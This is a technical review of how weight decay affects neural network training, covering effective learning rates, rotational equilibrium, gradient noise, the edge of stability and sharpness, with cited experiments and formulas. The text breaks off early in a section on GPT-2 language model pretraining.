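The learning rate η affects the direction of the weight vector w only through the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖². Hoffer, Banner and colleagues proved this for SGD, up to terms of order η², in *Norm matters* (2018). Adam rescales the gradient, which removes one factor of ‖w‖, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

Without weight decay, each step adds η²G/s to s = ‖w‖², so s² grows by about 2η²G per step. If G stays constant, then once the starting norm has become negligible, step t turns the weights by about 1/√(2t) radians, whatever the learning rate, so training slows down even if η stays fixed. At the end of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128, the angle per step is about 0.0025 radians.

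### The balance between growth and decay

Weight decay has almost no direct effect on the direction of the weights. According to *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026), the shrinkage factor 1 − ηλ cancels when we compute the new direction, which leaves a gradient step with learning rate η/(1 − ηλ). For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this rate is 0.005% larger than η. Weight decay has its effect by changing the norm of the weights over thousands of steps.

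In each step, decay removes about 2ηλs from the squared norm and the gradient adds η²G/s:

sₜ₊₁ ≈ sₜ − 2ηλsₜ + η²G/sₜ

The two terms cancel when s² = ηG/(2λ). At that norm, the angle per step is

η√G/s = √(2ηλ)

The angle the weights turn per step depends on the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient, but not on the gradient size G. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is 0.01 radian, or about 0.6 degrees. The weights return to their equilibrium length because weights that are too long have small gradients and shrink, while weights that are too short have large gradients and grow. The gap between s² and its final value shrinks by a fraction 4ηλ per step, so it falls by a factor of e every 5,000 steps, or about 13 epochs on CIFAR-10.

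Van Laarhoven's table gives the effective learning rate at equilibrium as proportional to √(η/λ), but the weight norm in the same table implies √(ηλ). His experiments fit √(ηλ). With SGD on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, so the best settings all had the same product ηλ.

Momentum that keeps a fraction α of the running sum multiplies each gradient's total effect by 1/(1 − α), which raises the balanced s² to ηG/(2λ(1 − α)). The expected squared length of a single step is η²G/(s(1 − α²)). Dividing it by s gives the squared angle, so the angle is

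√(2ηλ/(1 + α))

With momentum α = 0.9, the weights rotate by 0.0073 radian per step at equilibrium, compared with 0.01 without momentum. They still travel further over many steps because successive steps point in similar directions. They also reach equilibrium about ten times sooner, with a time constant of roughly 500 steps.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Spherical Motion Dynamics* that the norm and the angle converge to these values if the size of the unit-norm gradient changes slowly. They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a fixed learning rate, with and without momentum, and the angles they measured matched the formulas.

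Typical training lowers the learning rate in stages, and the balance takes time to recover after each drop. When η falls tenfold, the effective learning rate immediately falls tenfold too. The weights then slowly shrink to their new norm, and the effective rate rises until it is √10 ≈ 3.2 times below its old value. In the standard ImageNet schedule, with λ = 0.0001 and momentum 0.9, the formula of Wan and colleagues gives about 58,000 steps for this recovery after the first drop and 580,000 after the second, which is more than the roughly 450,000 steps in the whole run. The angles recovered within 15 epochs of the first drop but did not recover after the later ones. When Wan and colleagues divided the weights by the fourth root of 10 at each drop, the angles matched the formula throughout.

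### Copying the effective learning rate without weight decay

Hoffer and colleagues tested whether training without weight decay works as well at the same effective learning rate, using a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10. They recorded the norm of each channel's weights in a run with weight decay, then trained without it and multiplied the learning rate for each channel by

‖w‖² / ‖w with decay‖²

Test accuracy stayed close to that of the run with weight decay throughout training. Another run kept the learning rate constant and reset the weight norms after every step to those of the run with weight decay. Where the original schedule divided the learning rate by 10, this run instead multiplied the norms by √10. Its test accuracy was also similar.

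Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested which layers need weight decay, using networks with batch normalization in every layer except the last. On CIFAR-100, decaying only the normalized layers gave most of the benefit with both SGD and Adam, while decaying the last layer made no visible difference. We would expect the opposite if weight decay worked by limiting the functions the network can represent, because it could do so directly only in the last layer.

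They also trained a ResNet32 without weight decay and rescaled each layer after every epoch to the norm it had in a run with weight decay. Weight decay normally adds about 4 points on this task. Rescaling the normalized layers recovered almost all of that gain, and adding weight decay to the last layer recovered the rest.

For a perfectly scale-invariant layer, matching the effective learning rate was guaranteed to reproduce the effect of weight decay, because two runs with the same weight directions, batches and effective learning rates take the same steps. The experiments are informative because real networks also have layers and parameters that are not scale-invariant, and these turned out to matter little.

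Copying the learning-rate schedule also requires first finishing a run with weight decay. This shows that a schedule can replace weight decay, but not that anyone would have found the schedule without it.

### Weight decay as a growing learning rate

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, derived such a schedule without copying any norms. Multiplying the weights by c and the learning rate by c² leaves the effective learning rate η/‖w‖² unchanged, and with it the direction of the weights after every later step. We can therefore undo the shrinkage at each step, as long as we raise the learning rate to compensate. For SGD without momentum, training with weight decay λ and a constant learning rate η produces exactly the same sequence of functions as training without weight decay at the learning rate

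η (1 − ηλ)^(−2t−1)

at step t. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this rate grows by 0.01% per step, or 4% per epoch. With 90% momentum the growth is about 48% per epoch, and by epoch 80 the learning rate is around 4 trillion. The weights grow along with it, and normalization hides their size from the rest of the network.

They tested the schedule on a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. To make the network fully scale-invariant, they froze the last layer and the adjustable scales and offsets in batch normalization. The schedule gave nearly the same accuracy curves as weight decay, both for a learning rate that falls in steps and for one that follows a cosine curve.

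This means that, for scale-invariant networks, an adjusted learning-rate schedule can replace weight decay exactly. The equivalent run has no penalty in its objective, so the penalty cannot be what makes the solution better.

Normalization and weight decay together can also prevent training from converging. Once the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradient is tiny, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. This raises the effective learning rate until a step moves the network out of the minimum. Li and Arora proved for a simple classifier that SGD reaches the minimum with either method alone, but that with both, its error repeatedly rises above a level of order √(ηλ). *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) attributes spikes in the training loss to the same combination. In its small test network, weight decay shrank the two scale-invariant layers much more than the output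 layer.

### The intrinsic learning rate

Since √(2ηλ) depends only on the product ηλ, two runs with the same product should end up in the same state even if their learning rates differ. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, called ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. They conjectured that after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), the distribution of a normalized network's outputs no longer depends on how training began.

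They trained a small scale-invariant network on handwritten digits 500 times under each of three schedules. The first kept the learning rate η and the weight decay λ constant. The second started with η four times as high and halved it after epochs 40 and 80, and the third did this with λ instead. From epoch 81, all three schedules had the same product ηλ, and their average training and test errors were almost identical. On CIFAR-10, five runs with random schedules for the first 500 epochs also converged to the same accuracy and weight norm after switching to the same settings.

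They then measured the recovery time directly. After a VGG16 network had reached its balance, they divided η by 10 and multiplied λ by 10. This left the final state the same but made the effective learning rate ten times too low. The recovery time, in steps, was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ), as they had conjectured.

Their theory also implies that a large initial learning rate mainly saves time. In one run, they started with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the usual 0.1 and waited 5,000 epochs before lowering it, and the network matched the accuracy of standard training.

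*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) extends this work by treating the balanced state like a gas. Under a simplified model of gradient noise, the relations between the learning rate, weight decay and the weight norm have the same form as the ideal gas laws. The paper's main predictions also held in trained networks.

The product ηλ does not fully determine how ordinary networks train, because biases and the scales inside normalization layers usually have no weight decay. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with many pairs of η and λ, keeping the product at 0.0005. Accuracy still varied considerably. At small η the biases hardly moved, and accuracy was about as low as with frozen biases, while at large η the biases changed too fast. So λ also sets how fast the weights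 learn relative to the other parameters.

### Balance across layers

Kosson and colleagues also worked out the balance for each neuron separately and for other optimizers. With AdamW, a gradient step has roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, and each neuron's weights settle into turning by

√(2ηλ (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

per step, where β₁ is the fraction of the running average of gradients that AdamW keeps. The angle is the same for every neuron, so all parts of the network learn at a similar pace.

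With Adam and an L2 penalty, the angle also depends on the size of each neuron's gradients. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, some layers turned about 30 times as fast as others. Producing that spread with AdamW would take learning rates that differ about a thousandfold. Test accuracy was about half a point lower than with AdamW, and forcing all layers to turn at the same rate roughly closed the gap. This suggests that decoupled weight decay may work well less because it penalizes all weights uniformly, as Loshchilov and Hutter argued, than because it makes all layers learn equally fast.

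To test whether turning at the right speed is enough, Kosson and colleagues modified AdamW so that it keeps every neuron's weight norm constant and turns the weights by the predicted angle on average. Nothing decays in this version, and λ survives only as a number in the formula for the angle. These were the results:

| Task | AdamW | AdamW, λ = 0 | Fixed norm, same settings | Fixed norm, light tuning |
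|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, batch size 128 (accuracy, %) | 92.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 | – |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, batch size 2,048 (accuracy, %) | 91.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 72.1 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Transformer, German–English translation (BLEU score) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 34.7 |

The fixed-norm version recovered the benefit of weight decay in all the image tasks. It failed on translation before tuning, which also fits the theory. The decay coefficient λ in the translation recipe was so small that ordinary training never got near the balance, and the balance angle for that λ is far too small. After light tuning of λ, the modified optimizer matched the original.

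### Fixing the norm directly

Van Laarhoven had already tried resetting the weights to norm 1 after every update. λ then made almost no difference to test error, unless it was very large. Resetting the norm has become much more popular since 2025, especially for language models. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) includes a proof that weight decay has no first-order effect when the optimizer does this.

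One such method is Hyperball, from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026). *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) describes it as keeping each weight matrix W at its initial norm R. Hyperball rescales the optimizer's proposed update to a matrix V that also has norm R, computes W − ηV, and scales the result back to norm R. If V is perpendicular to W, the final rescaling multiplies everything by 1/√(1 + η²), or about 1 − η²/2, which is equivalent to weight decay with ηλ = η²/2. The formula √(2ηλ) then gives an angle of η per step, which matches how far Hyperball turns the weights. Fixing the norm is thus a form of weight decay whose strength adjusts automatically.

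*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning, where the training data shift as the agent's behaviour changes. It normalizes both the weights and the signals inside the network, as earlier work had done for image-generating diffusion models.

A milder approach is to keep weight decay but stop the norm from drifting. When an optimizer takes steps of a fixed length, the balanced squared norm is proportional to η/λ, so it falls during training as the learning rate does. Lowering λ in proportion to η would keep it constant. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* tested this with a small vision transformer on ImageNet and found steadier weight and gradient norms. Weight decay still needed tuning. In one 30-epoch sweep, accuracy was 72.1% at λ = 0.04, peaked at 73.3% at 0.08, and fell to 72.5% at 0.16.

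### Networks that are not scale-invariant

The derivation above used scale invariance to show that the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) points out that random noise is also perpendicular to the weights on average, because a random update is as likely to point along the weights as against them. The weight norm therefore grows and settles in much the same way without normalization, as long as noise dominates the gradient.

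Kosson and colleagues show that a consistent gradient component along the weights acts like extra weight decay, which can be positive or negative. In a ResNet-50, for example, this component slightly slowed the rotation of the weights in the final layer, which is not scale-invariant.

In a network without batch normalization, the norm of the weights also affects the output, so copying the effective learning rate cannot reproduce everything weight decay does. VGG16 and ResNet32 both gained more than a point from weight decay without batch normalization, and control of the step size alone does not explain these gains.

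Zhang, Wang and colleagues found another mechanism with K-FAC, an optimizer that rescales gradients using an estimate of the loss's curvature. In its ideal form, K-FAC takes steps that do not depend on the scale of the weights, so weight decay cannot work by changing the effective learning rate. Yet weight decay raised the accuracy of a ResNet32 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 from 85.2% to 90.6% with one version of K-FAC. They argue that weight decay there makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. With weight decay, the squared norm of the output's derivative with respect to the input fell from 2,115 to 64 under K-FAC and from 2,765 to 1,074 under SGD. This mechanism looks much more like the landscape account than control of the step size.

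D'Angelo and colleagues object that the effective learning rate cannot be a general explanation, since it depends on scale invariance. But their experiments also count against the landscape account. Their networks with equal weight norms but different test errors also had the same λ and training cross-entropy, so the penalized objective had the same value. The networks differed in their learning rate during the first 250 epochs, and those trained at a large one had lower test error.

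Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger effective learning rate improves test accuracy because larger steps bring more gradient noise, which acts as a regularizer. But Li and colleagues found that a larger rate is not always better. Networks that reached the balance at a smaller ηλ had higher test accuracy after the final drop in the learning rate, though they took much longer to reach that balance.

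Li and Arora show that in a scale-invariant network trained with infinitely small steps and no noise, weight decay changes only how fast the weights move along their path. Any improvement in the solution must therefore come from the finite size of the steps or from the noise in them.

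## Weight decay, gradient noise and the curvature of the loss

Weight decay might improve generalization through gradient noise or through the finite size of the training steps. For image classifiers trained over many epochs, D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the benefit to the noise. They argue that weight decay stops the training loss from falling to zero, so the gradient noise persists and pushes the network towards functions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Other researchers have studied the effect of finite steps and how weight decay changes the curvature of the loss along the training path.

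### How weight decay keeps the noise alive

In a network with two classes and a single output h, the gradient of the loss on training example i is a product:

∇ℓᵢ(w) = ℓ′ᵢ ∇h(xᵢ)

Here ∇h(xᵢ) is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, and ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Under cross-entropy, the size of ℓ′ᵢ is one minus the network's probability for the correct class, so it is 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 0.001 when it is 99.9%. Once the network is confident in the correct class for every example, the gradients are tiny and vary little between mini-batches. D'Angelo and colleagues show that the average squared noise is at most the training loss times the largest value of ‖∇h‖².

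Without weight decay, the gradient noise disappears as the cross-entropy falls towards zero. With weight decay and a large learning rate, the weight norm drops quickly and then stays within a narrow range. The training loss levels off and falls further only when the learning rate is lowered. This happened in a VGG network without batch normalization as well as in ResNets, so it does not depend on scale invariance.

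Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, called this levelling-off loss stabilization. They attributed it to large steps carrying the weights back and forth across a valley of the loss, so that the weights never settle at the bottom. They proved this for a model with one weight θ that predicts θ²x, where the correct value of θ is 1. For a certain range of learning rates, θ ends up alternating between values below and above 1, and the loss never falls below a fixed positive level.

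Time spent at this level seems to be useful. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay but without momentum or augmentation. Test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and its schedule. Staying longer at the large learning rate improved generalization, even though the training loss was not falling.

### Why noise would favour a small Jacobian

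Gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Each example's gradient is a multiple of ∇h(xᵢ), so the noise moves a weight a lot if the output depends strongly on that weight and very little otherwise.

Noise proportional to the quantity it disturbs tends to shrink that quantity. Suppose each step multiplies a number by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. One step up and one step down leave it at 0.99 of its starting value, so after 1,000 steps it will typically be below 1% of that value.

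The effect is easiest to see in a diagonal linear network, whose output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ over the inputs xᵢ, with weights uᵢ and vᵢ. The derivative with respect to uᵢ is vᵢxᵢ, so the noise in uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and the noise in vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ. The products uᵢvᵢ that are not needed to fit the data shrink towards zero, while the loss gradient restores the others. When the learning rate is lowered, the network converges to a predictor that uses few inputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that deep networks behave similarly, and that the noise shrinks ∇h wherever it is not needed to fit the data. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit would then be active on fewer training examples.

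The Jacobian norm ‖J(w)‖ measures the overall size of these derivatives, and its square is the average of ‖∇h(xᵢ)‖² over the training set. A network with a small Jacobian norm computes nearly the same function after a small change to its weights.

### The conjecture

The extra noise term that D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture is a multiple of the squared Jacobian norm. On average, SGD with weight decay would then minimize

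L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

where σ is the typical size of ℓ′. The strength of the last term depends on where the loss levels off. If the network gives every correct class a probability of 0.9, σ² is 0.01. If it gives every correct class 0.999, σ² is 0.000001, and the Jacobian term is 10,000 times weaker. Weight decay therefore acts on this objective twice, directly through the penalty and indirectly by keeping σ large. They think the indirect effect is the one that matters.

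The formula rests on three approximations:

- **The noise is Gaussian**, with the same mean and covariance as the real noise.
- **The noise is much larger than the average gradient**, so the average gradient's contribution to the covariance is negligible.
- **ℓ′ has the same size for every example.** This looks doubtful for a network that has fitted most images and still struggles with a few. But when they computed the eigenvalues of the noise covariance for a ResNet-18 with and without this approximation, the two distributions overlapped substantially.

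The conjecture states that the network's outputs settle into a stable distribution whose mean is the output of a network at a stationary point of the objective above. It concerns the outputs because Li, Lyu and Arora had found evidence that the weights do not settle into a stable distribution.

Nobody has proved this for the case D'Angelo and colleagues need, which is training with cross-entropy, ordinary mini-batch noise and a loss well above zero. The closest theorems add random noise to the labels at every step, mostly use the squared loss, and describe the end of training, when the loss is almost zero.

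### The experiments on ResNet-18

To test the conjecture, D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with many combinations of η and λ, without momentum or augmentation. Because the weights keep jumping around at a large learning rate, they evaluated a moving average of them, which keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. These are some of the test errors on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs, in percent:

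| | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| λ = 0.001 | 33 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| λ = 0.005 | 34 | 16 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| λ = 0.01 | 34 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 13 |

Weight decay makes no difference at the smallest learning rate, but at η = 0.1 it lowers the error from 13% to 9%. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 without weight decay lowers the error by 20 points, so most of the gain in this table comes from the learning rate.

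On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, they tried nine learning rates and ten values of λ. Combinations with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors and similar Jacobian norms. As ηλ increased, the training loss and the noise scale σ rose and the Jacobian norm fell steadily, as the conjecture predicts. The test error fell and then rose, which they interpret as too little regularization at small ηλ and too much at large ηλ.

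They put the best product ηλ for Tiny-ImageNet at about 0.005. The largest values they list are η = 0.25 and λ = 0.02, which give that same product, so none of the listed runs could have shown the error rising beyond it. The true optimum may be lower. On CIFAR-10, the lowest errors occur at products between about 0.0002 and 0.001.

The product ηλ also predicts the error less well when it is small. In the table, the runs with η = 0.001, λ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, λ = 0.001 have the same product, but their errors are 34% and 21%. One possible reason is that training takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to approach its steady state. For both runs that is 100,000 steps, which is probably more than 100 epochs provide.

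In another experiment, they trained a scale-invariant ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and reset its weights to norm 1 after every step to keep the weight norm constant. They used eight learning rates for the first 100 epochs and then lowered them all to 0.0001. The final test error was still U-shaped in the initial learning rate. This ties the conjecture to the effective learning rate, because a high effective learning rate keeps the loss and the noise high in a normalized network.

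#### Averaging the weights or lowering the learning rate

The noise may lead the network to a good region, but it also makes its predictions worse at any given moment, so training has to remove it at the end, either by averaging the weights or by lowering the learning rate. In these experiments, averaging was consistently slightly better, and it needs no extra gradient steps.

D'Angelo and colleagues also checked whether the averaged weights represent the average function. They saved a copy of the network every 10 epochs, averaged the copies' predictions, and compared the result with the predictions of the network with averaged weights. The test accuracies were similar, and the total variation distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities (0 means identical, 1 means no overlap) was between 0.01 and 0.15.

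Lowering the learning rate gave a more mixed result. Every three epochs, they trained a copy of the current network for another 100 epochs at η = 0.001 without weight decay. The longer the original had trained at the large learning rate, the smaller the Jacobian norm of its copy, which supports the conjecture. But copies from runs with larger learning rates ended up with *larger* Jacobian norms than copies from runs with smaller ones, the opposite of the order among the averaged networks.

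They suggest that lowering η and removing the decay changes the noise, and so changes the objective that SGD follows. That may be right, but most practitioners do lower the learning rate, so the conjecture's main prediction fails for the networks used in practice. This makes it hard to conclude that large learning rates generalize better because they reduce the Jacobian norm. The experiments also only measure the Jacobian norm. Changing it directly and checking whether test accuracy changes with it would give stronger evidence.

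### Training without gradient noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, came close to doing this. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the gradient on all 50,000 images at every step, which removes the mini-batch noise. With the usual settings, this was about 20 points worse than SGD. They then closed the gap in stages:

| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
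|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer training, higher η | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| … with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| … with a gradient penalty and η doubled | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| … with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Gradient clipping limits the length of each step by shortening any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, here 0.25. The gradient penalty comes from earlier theoretical work on SGD with a finite learning rate. On average, SGD approximately follows the gradient flow of

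L(w) + (η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_B(w)‖²

where L_B is the loss on mini-batch B. In other words, SGD implicitly prefers places where the gradient of each mini-batch is small. Geiping and colleagues added the second term to the loss explicitly, using fixed blocks of images.

This penalty is closely related to the conjecture of D'Angelo and colleagues. If each block contains one image, ‖∇L_B‖² is (ℓ′ᵢ)²‖∇h(xᵢ)‖². If ℓ′ has about the same size for every image, the penalty becomes (η/4)σ²‖J(w)‖², which is the conjectured noise term apart from the factor of 4. Accuracy improved slightly when the blocks shrank from 128 images to 32. The match is imperfect because training can also reduce the explicit penalty by fitting the images more closely, which lowers σ.

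Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD barely changed accuracy (95.81% against 95.70%). We would expect this if SGD already has the same effect as the penalty.

In the table, longer training accounts for 12 of the 20 points in the gap and clipping for another 6.5, while the penalty and the remaining changes account for less than 2. Clipping brought the training loss to about the level that SGD reaches, so most of the gap came from an optimization problem, not from the lack of regularization from noise.

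These runs still used random augmentation, but the result held without it. Full-batch training on a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image, with no randomness, reached 95.11%.

Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for good generalization on this task. But this does not refute the noise account, because Geiping and colleagues had to replace the noise with a penalty that imitates it. They also kept weight decay throughout, so their results do not show whether it is still needed once the penalty is in the loss. They note that weight decay kept the effective learning rate from falling over the 3,000 steps, which suggests that it was still controlling the step size.

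### The edge of stability

Full-batch training needed gradient clipping because the loss kept spiking. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) had shown in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that full-batch training usually takes place near the highest curvature at which the learning rate is stable.

The curvature of the loss limits the learning rate η. On a one-dimensional quadratic loss ½ax², each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.02 and curvature a = 90, this factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at each step but shrinks toward zero. With a = 110, the factor is −1.2, and the oscillations grow without limit. Gradient descent becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/η, which is 100 here. In a network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the training loss.

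Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent tends to raise the sharpness until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They call this process progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. With an ordinary learning rate, it rose to about 2/η and hovered at or just above that value. The loss then fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

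The learning rate η sets a ceiling of 2/η on the sharpness. In one run, lowering η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 raised the ceiling from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped when it reached the new ceiling.

Large oscillations lower the sharpness, which keeps gradient descent from diverging at the ceiling of 2/η. As the weights swing further along the direction of greatest curvature, the gradient steps gain a component towards flatter regions. The sharpness then falls below 2/η, the oscillations shrink, and progressive sharpening resumes.

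### What weight decay does at the edge

An L2 penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Gradient descent with learning rate η on the penalized loss therefore becomes unstable when the sharpness of the original loss reaches 2/η − λ. At η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the penalty lowers this threshold from 100 to 99.98, so we might expect weight decay to make no visible difference.

Saether and colleagues found that weight decay has a large effect on how the curvature of the loss changes during training. They trained two small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent with the squared loss. One was a fully connected network with about 657,000 weights, and the other was a convolutional network with about 31,000. In both, stronger weight decay slowed progressive sharpening and delayed the arrival at the edge of stability.

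After that, the sharpness in the convolutional network still reached about 2/η, but weight decay damped its oscillations. In the fully connected network, the sharpness levelled off at a lower value once λ exceeded a critical value. At η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, it levelled off at about 80 instead of 99.98, and the results were consistent across six random seeds.

#### The oscillator model

Their model follows two quantities. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the steepest direction, and y the sharpness minus 2/η. Leaving out a small term that only shifts the centre of the oscillation, each step gives

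xₜ₊₁ ≈ −xₜ (1 + ηyₜ + ηλ)

yₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηλ) yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2 − λc)

The minus sign in the first equation makes the weights jump from side to side, and the jumps grow whenever y is above −λ. In the second equation, α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and βxₜ²/2 is the pull towards flatter regions, which grows with the size of the jumps. The constant c is the inner product of the weights with the gradient of the sharpness. When c is positive, shrinking the weights lowers the sharpness at a rate of λc.

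If c is small, the system behaves like a pendulum with friction. The sharpness swings around 2/η − λ, and the swings die out as e^(−ηλt/2) over t steps. This qualitatively matches the damping in the convolutional network, but the predicted rate looks slow. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.02, the swings would take 10,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, whereas the network showed strong damping soon after it reached the edge.

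If c is larger than α/λ + λ, weight decay lowers the sharpness faster than progressive sharpening raises it, before the sharpness reaches the ceiling. The sharpness then levels off at 2/η + α/λ − c. Saether and colleagues measured α and c during training. In the fully connected network, c crossed the critical value before the sharpness reached 2/η, but in the convolutional network it did not. They do not yet know why the architectures differ.

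The model's equations predict that the jumps vanish on the lower plateau. The quadratic calculation leads to the same prediction. At a sharpness of 80, the factor is 1 − 0.02 × 80 = −0.6, so any oscillation should die out within a few steps. Yet the loss in the real network kept rising and falling. Saether and colleagues conclude that the network is still at the edge of stability in a broader sense, and that low sharpness does not prove that training is stable. So whether weight decay "stabilizes" training depends on what the word means. It lowers the curvature and calms the oscillations in some networks, but training still takes place at the limit of stability.

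Under the squared loss, once a network fits its data well, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian and each of its rows is the derivative of one output with respect to the weights. Saether and colleagues found that this eigenvalue falls as λ rises. Weight decay can therefore reduce the Jacobian, at least in its largest direction, even without gradient noise.

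These results all come from small networks trained without mini-batches. Under SGD, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η. According to *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), a different quantity, batch sharpness, governs stability under SGD, and its connection to generalization is largely unexplored.

### Does lower sharpness mean lower test error?

Many researchers have argued that flat minima, those with low sharpness, generalize better. If so, the lower plateau would explain part of the benefit of weight decay. But Saether and colleagues report only that raising λ past the critical value does not harm the test loss, and other evidence mostly does not support a link between flatness and generalization.

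Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, trained a VGG-11 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 at batch sizes of 100 and 5,000. Raising the learning rate lowered the sharpness at both batch sizes. It improved test accuracy at the small batch size, but accuracy stopped improving at the large one. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar sharpness. This fits the noise account better than the curvature account, since a large learning rate helped only when there was enough noise for it to amplify.

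Weight decay can even lead to a sharper minimum. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained several types of image classifier on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet with and without weight decay, augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that seeks flat minima. The regularized networks often ended in sharper minima than unregularized ones and still generalized better. Their sharpness measures do not change when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate, because such a rescaling can make the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large without changing the function.

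This seems to contradict the lower plateau that Saether and colleagues found, but the choice of loss may explain the difference. Under cross-entropy, the curvature shrinks as the network becomes more confident, which is why Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness drop at the end of training. An unregularized network that keeps growing more confident will therefore look flat, however well or badly it classifies new images. Weight decay limits the network's confidence, which keeps the curvature from vanishing. Saether and colleagues used the squared loss, which does not have this effect.

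*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of models. Sharpness correlated with generalization within some narrow groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one kind of augmentation, but not across all the models together.

Sharpness may be more informative when combined with a measure of complexity. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, compared pairs of trained networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss. With suitable measures, this was rare in most settings. Sharpness measured over sizeable changes to the weights often worked much better than the Hessian, which describes only infinitesimal changes.

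They also found that the plain weight norm can be a useful measure of complexity for networks trained by SGD with weight decay. This is compatible with the runs in which D'Angelo and colleagues found different test errors at the same norm, because the norm is only one of the two factors. But these findings are correlations across trained networks, so they do not show that weight decay improves test accuracy by lowering the norm or the sharpness. Even the best pairs of measures explained some settings poorly.

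## Weight decay in single-pass language model training

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and usually processes each token only about once. Because every mini-batch is new to the model, the training loss already estimates the loss on unseen text, and a regularizer has almost no generalization gap to close. Developers still use weight decay, and the GPT-3 paper gives "a small amount of regularization" as the reason.

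D'Angelo and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason. They trained ResNet-18 networks on between 10,000 and 5 million images from CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. Every run processed 5 million images in total, which meant 500 passes over the smallest set and one over the largest. In the single-pass run the generalization gap vanished, yet weight decay still improved accuracy slightly, so it must have made training itself more effective.

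### Copying the effective learning rate in GPT-2

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that AdamW reached a training loss about 0.02 lower than Adam without decay, though the advantage appeared only after about 80% of the run. To study this pattern at a smaller scale, D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each of a run's 50,000 steps used 256 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 billion tokens. They used AdamW with a peak learning rate η of 0.0006, which fell tenfold along a cosine curve.

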